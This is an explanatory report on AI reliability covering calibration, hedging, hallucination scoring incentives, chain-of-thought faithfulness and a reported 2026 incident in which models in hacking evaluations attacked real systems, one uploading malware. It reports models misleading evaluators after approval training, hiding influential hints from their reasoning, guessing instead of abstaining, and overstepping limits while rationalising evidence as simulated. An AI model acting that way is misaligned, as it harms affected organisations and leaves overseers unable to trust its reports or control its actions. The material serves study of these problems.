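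A later paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), reports two studies of people judging answers with access to an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. In one study, the judges could question the system freely, and some first had to consider its arguments for both possible answers. The paper concludes that giving such judges meaningful help is "non-trivial". An assistant that is usually right encourages automation bias, which the judge has to resist in the few cases where the assistant is wrong.

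*LLM Wardens* (2026) studies a more independent helper in simulated conversations and in conversations with real users. A second language model, the warden, follows the conversation but can't see the first model's private reasoning. After each turn, it either sends the user a private warning or stays silent. The warden is designed for cases where an AI may be trying to persuade the user of something against the user's interests. Wen's results with the probe are a reason to test wardens separately on models that mislead without having been trained or told to. Users who take a warden's silence to mean that an answer is sound may also check it less than they would have alone.

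### Rewarding results instead of approval

When a task has a correct answer, developers can reward the model for reaching it rather than for winning approval. Wen and colleagues tried this as a control, using 160 of their questions. They rewarded the reading model only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only when its program passed every available test. Accuracy improved on both tasks, and the evaluator false positive rate rose much less than under the approval-based rewards. The people judging the programs also became more confident and better at knowing when they were right.

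But approval rose only slightly or even fell. The reading model's training did not reward better explanations, and its explanations were often unconvincing, so judges tended to say they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone might therefore have picked the version that fooled people over the one that was right more often.

Checking results works better when the check is more thorough. The reward that produced misleading programs in the main experiment did check results with real tests, but a program had to pass only the two simplest. The problems came with an average of 34 tests each, so a program that passed those two still had plenty of room to be wrong. The control used all the tests, which left much less room for error.

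Many of the answers people seek from a chatbot can't be checked by running a test. OpenAI says one of its biggest lessons from the GPT-4o update was how many people now use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Its plan for such conversations includes giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when bad advice soon leads to a bad result that the user recognizes. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone who never finds out the advice was wrong may stay satisfied with it for years.

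## How sure a language model sounds

Someone who can't check a chatbot's answer has to judge it partly by its tone. Sounding certain misleads readers when the model had little basis for its answer. Even if the answer happens to be right, the reader will trust the next one too much.

### From probability to belief

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing among the more likely ones. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. If C gets 46 percent, that is the model's *internal confidence* in C. The wording of its answer also expresses a level of confidence, since "The answer is C because" sounds surer than "It might be C". Chatbots don't normally display their probabilities, so readers usually judge how likely an answer is to be right from the words alone. *What Large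 Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the possible gap with a model whose internal confidence is 46 percent and a reader who thinks the answer has a 95 percent chance of being right.

A language model's internal probability may not match how often the model is right, its words may not match that probability, and the reader may take more from the words than they express.

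### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* means that stated confidence matches how often one is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she gave a 70 percent chance of rain. A single forecast or answer can't show calibration, so researchers have to look at many together.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

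ECE = Σ (n / N) × |confidence − accuracy|

Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. Suppose a model answers 20 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The ECE is 0.15, so the model's confidence is off by 15 percentage points on average. Its overall confidence of 75 percent is only 10 points above its overall accuracy of 65 percent, because its confidence was too low in the last group. The ECE counts both underconfidence and overconfidence as errors, so it doesn't show by itself whether a model is overconfident.

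A low ECE is not enough to make confidence useful. If this model had claimed 65 percent confidence in all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which seven were wrong. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, as they did for the X-ray classifiers, to see whether right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones.

### What readers took from the explanations

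Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people and gave each of them 40 questions that a language model had answered. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high school physics, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions in a few words. Trivia answers have no option letters whose probabilities could be compared, so the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

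Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people read versions that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The last column of the table includes only cases from the second experiment where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

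| Model | ECE of internal confidence | Readers' ECE, default explanations | Readers' ECE, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

When people read GPT-3.5's default explanations, their confidence in its answers was off by about 26 points, while the model's internal confidence was off by about 10. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information that their explanations did not convey.

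Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of high and low internal confidence, so they included many hard questions. GPT-4o mini was right on 85 percent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but on only 63 percent of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual performance would have been too confident regardless of the explanations. This can't explain the low AUC, however, because the AUC depends only on whether readers rated right answers above wrong ones.

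Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Readers trusted the long explanations most, then the short ones, then a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. A person's detailed explanation often reflects some knowledge of the subject, but a language model can write one for almost any answer.

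Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities justify, though they tested neither. Training on human approval may favour a detailed, assertive style because people prefer it. Or a model that has already written an answer may continue with text that fits it, whatever probability it had given the alternatives.

### Matching the wording to the probability

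If the wording misleads readers, developers could make it depend on the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this with their existing ratings. For GPT-3.5, the best rule used "not sure" up to 65 percent confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent, and "sure" above that. They kept only the ratings from participants who had happened to see the wording this rule would have chosen.

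Readers' ECE fell for all three models, and their AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. GPT-4o mini's readers became better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, which was possible because the model was somewhat underconfident. The researchers chose the cut-off points using the same ratings on which they measured the improvement, which inflates the result. But for GPT-3.5, the average ECE across all the cut-offs they tried was still 0.203, well below the 0.264 for default explanations.

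The matched wording helped participants know when to doubt the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions.

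The method of producing hedged explanations could also introduce errors. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together must move at the same velocity. Told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together. In a shorter version of the explanation, it switched to a wrong answer. A model that has to sound doubtful may invent a reason for doubt, so a hedge that corrects a reader's false belief about the model can also give the reader a false belief about physics.

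### "I'm not sure, but"

Small changes in wording can strongly affect how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this in a simulated trivia task, using set phrases instead of real chatbot answers. People relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, and on answers beginning "I am certain it's" 96 percent of the time. The rate was 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure" and 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure", although many speakers would use the two interchangeably. A developer who wants to express a particular probability in words therefore has to test the exact phrase.

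Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in more realistic conditions. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. One group worked without AI. Three other groups saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, selected so that half were wrong. One of the three saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

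| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 92 | 94 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Desire to use the system, out of 5 | | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised accuracy by about 9. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant. People also reported searching the internet themselves for 34 percent of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23 percent of the unhedged answers in the same group.

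These hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong, because the researchers had assigned them at random. The hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to rely on it less was useful. If a system were right 95 percent of the time, random hedges could easily lead people to reject more right answers than wrong ones. The group without AI was still slightly more accurate than the group that saw first-person hedges, and it spent less time per question than the group that saw AI answers without hedges.

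Hedging some answers might also make the others look safer, though the ratings don't show this effect overall. People who sometimes saw first-person hedges rated their confidence in the unhedged answers at 3.88 out of 5, about the same as the 3.95 from people who never saw a hedge. Still, one participant said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

### Why models guess

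Language models often give a specific answer when "I don't know" would be more accurate. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

Part of the explanation is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps estimate how many similar facts are missing from it. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong,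 even if every document is accurate. Models rarely make such mistakes about capital cities, which the training text mentions repeatedly.

A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still hallucinate. Suppose it has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each probability is reasonable, but the model's answer contains only one date, such as "7 March", and the reader can't see that the model gave the other 364 the same probability.

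Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead, but common scoring rules discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so even a 1-in-365 chance is worth taking. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, that answer might score lower than a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

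Training that rewards only right answers creates the same incentive, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations. But developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that replaces guesses with "I don't know" can appear to make a model worse.

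Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report that OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong on more than three quarters of them, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have picked the model that was more likely to mislead its users.

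These guesses, like the imitated misconception about cracking knuckles, fit the working definition of accidental deception, because a correctly guessed date earns a point on the test whether or not anyone believes the wrong guesses.

### Making abstention worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where *t* is the confidence at which answering should start to pay. A model with a chance *p* of being right should answer if its expected score is above zero:

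p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives

p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), or p − pt > t − pt.

The term *pt* cancels from both sides, leaving *p* > *t*. So answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is greater than *t*.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper gives it as 2, a misprint that the 2026 version corrects.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
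|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25 percent chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses nothing, a model that guesses on the other 40 scores 70 on average, and a model that abstains on them scores 60. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the guesser averages 70 − 90 = −20, and the abstainer still scores 60.

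Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams use them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the scoring rule, which they call an *open rubric*. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the situation, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. If the prompt includes the penalty, the model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high. Testers can then vary the penalty and check whether the model adjusts.

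The 2026 paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. On 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced wrong answers for all four models but also reduced right ones. A developer who reports only accuracy would so have a reason to reject the method, but an open rubric that gives credit for abstaining can make it worth adopting.

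Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few tests for hallucination won't change much while the most prominent leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. They want the scoring on those leaderboards to change. Better search tools don't remove the problem, because the scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

### How well current models judge themselves

A threshold of 75 percent works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model gives its answers 80 percent confidence but gets only half of them right, it will answer when it should abstain, and with a penalty of 3 it will lose an average of one point per answer.

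Moore (2026), in the preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent commercially available models were still overconfident on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. This is awkward for users, who are more likely to need a warning on a hard question than on an easy one. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates.

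A highly accurate model may still guess instead of abstaining. According to the website Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 reached 57 percent accuracy in 2026 on a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. That was a record at the time, but the model was wrong "nearly nine times out of ten" on questions beyond its knowledge. If that figure refers to the 43 percent of questions it did not get right, the model gave about 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and abstained on about five. This is a second-hand account of a single test, so it deserves less weight than Moore's study, but it fits what Kalai and colleagues would expect from a model that developers had selected for accuracy.

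### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence as a number and reward it for getting that number right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A right answer with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90 percent confidence but only 0.04 at 20 percent.

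This could seem to encourage cheating, since a model that gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence pays no calibration penalty. The expected reward shows why that doesn't pay. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, so the model earns the most by accurately stating its chance of being right. The remaining term, p², grows with that chance, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. With a 60 percent chance of being right, stating 60 percent earns 0.36 on average and stating 100 percent earns 0.20. The deliberately wrong answer earns nothing.

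*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, has no upper limit and can make deliberate errors worthwhile. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right and an accurate stated confidence would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero stated confidence would earn 0.

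Confidence that is accurate on one kind of question may not be on another. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward based only on the Brier score. The model's ECE was about 16 percentage points on factual questions like those in its training, but about 33 points on school mathematics problems, which that training had not included. "80 percent sure" could therefore mean quite different things in the two subjects, and a user would have no way to tell. A more recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), aims to improve calibration without losing much accuracy by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

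Unlike an error penalty, the RLCR reward never makes abstaining the better choice, because p² is never below zero. An unsure model still guesses, but it reports low confidence. This protects users only if the product shows them the confidence score or uses it to decide when to withhold an answer.

### Whether people want hedged answers

One objection to hedging is that it makes a chatbot's answers less useful, and the results from Kim and colleagues partly support this. First-person hedges made people more accurate but less keen to use the system, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that tracks how many users return might therefore remove the wording that helps them most. Impersonal hedges did not reduce the desire to use the system, but they also had no significant effect on accuracy.

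Moderate wording may be a better compromise. When 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated AI help, a medium level of expressed uncertainty led to better performance, trust and satisfaction than a high or low level, regardless of how accurate the help was. But a wrong clue in a word game does little harm, and someone asking about a drug dose may need a much stronger warning.

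In these experiments, a few words changed how much people trusted an answer and how often they checked it, which weighs against another objection, that people will ignore hedges. But a typical participant in Kim's experiment finished in about 20 minutes, and someone who sees the same warning every day may stop reading it. A disclaimer under every answer, like the 65 percent confidence one model gave each time, also doesn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Hedges have a better chance of staying useful if they appear rarely and mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

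Numbers and charts are more precise than phrases, but Kim and colleagues note that people, including experts, often misread them. These formats can still help. In an experiment by Prabhudesai and colleagues, people estimating house prices slowed down and thought more analytically when they saw a chart of the system's uncertainty.

The best remedy depends partly on whether the reader can check the answer. Kim's participants could search the internet, so a hedge gave them a reason to look further. Steyvers's participants had no better source than the model, so a hedge only lowered their trust in its answer. When the reader can't check and a mistake would be serious, it is safer for the model not to answer, although this also withholds some answers that would have been right.

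A model can sometimes give a less specific answer instead of hedging or refusing. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so a model that knew only the season could have answered "Sometime in autumn". Kalai and colleagues point out that a binary test encourages answers like "September 30" instead, even when the model has grounds only for the vaguer one.

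## Models' explanations of their own reasoning

A confidence score can help a reader judge how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at it. To learn that, people ask the model to explain itself or read its *chain of thought*, the steps that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Sometimes these steps didn't produce the answer, but a reader who finds them sensible will naturally assume that they did.

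### Why an explanation is more output

A language model performs billions of calculations for every word it writes and keeps no record of them in words. When a user asks how it reached an answer, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. The explanation has no dedicated connection to the calculation it describes, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which was wired to the circuit whose state it showed.

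*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's explanation describes what produced the model's answer. A faithful explanation can describe a bad reason, such as "I chose B because a professor did". An explanation can also be unfaithful even if the answer is right and every sentence in the explanation is true.

An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced it. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model uses it when generating each later token. The written steps can therefore help produce the answer, as notes on paper help a person with long multiplication. But the model can also use information that it never writes down.

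### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes research that followed some of the calculations inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and studied how these patterns affect one another. They could test a suspected link by changing one of the patterns. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced its internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, it answered "Sacramento".

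To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations side by side. One estimated the rough size of the answer, which TechSpot gives as "92ish". The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic, and that nothing required its explanation to match its method.

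A user who checks this answer will find that 95 is correct and that carrying the 1 is a valid way to get it. The user's false belief is about how Claude got the answer. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so someone who thinks Claude does it may expect Claude to add twenty-digit numbers reliably. Claude's actual method, combining an estimate with a last digit, may not be reliable for numbers that long. Nobody intended to create this false belief, so it fits the working definition of accidental deception.

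Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral, and proposes that they add by manipulating these spirals. The AI company Goodfire describes a model that solves several smaller sums in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately works out the remainders that the total leaves when divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and combines them. These findings don't cover how models explain their addition, but they make it less likely that Claude's two-track method is peculiar to one model.

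Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's calculations, and some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a person hours. The evidence is therefore much better for how a model adds two-digit numbers than for how it produces pages of reasoning.

### Hints that change the answer

Most researchers instead test explanations from the outside. They add a hint to a question, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation mentions the hint. DeGrave and colleagues tested X-ray classifiers in a similar way by swapping the markers.

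In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts containing cues that pointed to an answer. Some prompts included worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern, and others attributed an answer to an authority. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites later cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but used the hint anyway.

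In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models by inserting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of openness. Further training that rewarded right answers improved disclosure only modestly before the gains levelled off.

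Young repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model first answered a question without a hint, then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that option, and then calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers.

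If a hint changes 40 of a model's answers and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 28 of them, the acknowledgment rate is 70 percent. Questions where the hint didn't change the answer don't count, because there was no influence to acknowledge.

The overall rate was 69.7 percent, ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation, since two models, both with 32 billion weights, had rates of 56.3 and 81.0 percent.

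The next table shows results for five of the hints. The sixth, a reordering of the options, changed too few answers for a useful comparison. In the first method, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second method searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
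|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

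The results of the word search and the judge differ most in the cases involving the professor. A model can mention in its chain of thought that a professor favours B, then give a seemingly independent argument for B. The word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but a judge assessing whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion may not.

These rates depend heavily on the method, so they are better for comparing models within one study than for estimating how often explanations leave something out. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge applied a broader standard, and that the model may have changed between the studies. He also ran each question without a hint only once, so some models may have switched to the hinted option by chance and had no influence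 to acknowledge. Such switches would lower the rate most for hints that seldom worked, such as the one about an earlier conversation.

Most users read the final answer, not the chain of thought. When Young searched both for words related to the hint, he found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young thinks this shows that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, the user sees an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint that changed it.

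Researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one sign of it, which is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter. Each argument may look sound on its own, but they can't both explain a preference for "yes". Reasoning models were more faithful than other models in this study, but not entirely faithful.

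*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to reconsider option B and find an argument that actually produces its answer, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not invented. This is a fair criticism of using one omission to measure faithfulness as a whole. But a reader who sees only the argument will still think the model would have chosen B without the hint, when in these tests it chose a different answer without it.

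### When an accurate explanation misleads

*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) locates the problem in how people interpret an explanation. It defines "explainability pitfalls" as harmful effects of AI explanations that nobody anticipated or intended, such as misplaced trust. A designer who knows about a pitfall can exploit it on purpose, which makes it a dark pattern.

Their example comes from a study in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and flowing lava to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in ordinary sentences, one used sentences without reasons, and the third showed only Q-values, which are numerical estimates of how good each possible action is. The participants did not know what the numbers meant or which action each one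 belonged to.

Participants with and without a background in AI put unwarranted faith in Q-values, the numbers that show how highly the robot rates each action. Those with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, and rated the robot they understood least as more intelligent. Many expected to use the numbers later, perhaps to diagnose a fault, although Q-values don't show why the robot rates an action highly. Participants without a background in AI took their inability to understand the numbers as a sign of intelligence. One of them mentioned the "cryptic incomprehensibility" of the robot's language.

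The numbers were real Q-values, so an unfaithful explanation did not cause the problem. The researchers had shown them in good faith and did not expect this reaction. The study recorded opinions about videos, so it does not show how much people would have relied on the robot in practice. Its result fits Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer chatbot explanations made readers more confident without helping them recognize wrong answers.

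Ehsan and Riedl don't expect designers to eliminate such pitfalls, because a pitfall often becomes visible only when people react to an explanation. They recommend testing explanations on people with different backgrounds and training both designers and users to recognize the problem. They also suggest explanations that make people stop and think, such as ones that invite a user to explore what the robot would do in a different situation. The paper does not test these proposals. It warns against treating a designer's lack of intent as an excuse.

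### Altering the reasoning and looking inside

A hint test alters the input, but researchers can also leave the question unchanged and alter the chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If the written steps produce the answer, damaging them should usually change the answer.

Suppose a model's written steps for 36 + 59 include "6 + 9 = 15", and a researcher changes the 15 to 14. A model that relies on its written steps should now answer 94. If the model still answers 95, it either got the answer some other way or noticed the mistake, and the test alone can't show which.

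Lanham and colleagues found that how much the models depended on their written reasoning varied considerably from task to task, so a good result on mathematics problems is weak evidence about legal questions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) relays a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank that existing tests of faithfulness can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside.

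Researchers can test a model's explanation more directly by comparing it with measurements of the model's internal activity. When Claude calculated the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal activity for the square root of 64, an intermediate step that also appeared in the written reasoning. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead there. Because the method captures only part of what the model does, finding a trace of a calculation is stronger evidence that it happened than finding no trace is that it didn't.

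Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by making the explanation produce the answer. Lyu and colleagues had a model translate a question into a computer program, then ran the program. The model might translate the question wrongly, but the reader can inspect the code that generated the result. This works for arithmetic and logic puzzles, but not for open-ended questions that nobody can write as a program.

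### What Anthropic claimed its models believed

In 2026, Anthropic used all of these checks to investigate why its own models had broken into real organizations' computer systems. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, explained that the models had been taking tests of hacking ability in which they had to retrieve secret information from a practice network. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

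The July report stated that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The main evidence for this was the models' own written reasoning, which regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. The report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and revised this view. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing their task.

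The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public software library, where 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results it had received during the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated only three results, about 1 percent, as such evidence. It had treated 72 percent as part of a simulation and had not considered whether the rest came from a real system.

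The comparison is slightly uneven because the fresh copies were asked directly about each result and had not seen the earlier context, including the prompt's assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance gave the original model some reason to discount evidence to the contrary, but the model kept doing so as the evidence accumulated. When security scanners installed its software, for example, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

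The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs at one point that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of runs, as before. If the model had continued only because it was confident that nothing was real, this doubt should have made it go ahead less often. When the researchers added a line stating that the target was on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded the software by the original route, although in 22 percent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

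In another test, the researchers paused the run and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. Its answers acknowledged this possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the researchers described the question as private. The model wrote these answers in response to the new questions, so they are not records of what it had concluded earlier. But the difference between the two rates shows that something other than the evidence was affecting the answers.

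The internal measurements were less clear. One tool turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning referred to a simulation, the tool found a signal that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions are themselves generated text, and Anthropic acknowledges that they can contain made-up content. The company regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

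The other two models' statements matched their behaviour better. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate from about 69 to 23 percent, as expected if the model's assumption about permission had influenced its behaviour.

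An internal research model concluded it was in a replica of the internet, but later stopped when it recognized a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. It stopped in every run when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when they inserted one that it was simulated. The model's written reasoning therefore affected its actions, even though it had reached its conclusion through a biased reading of the evidence.

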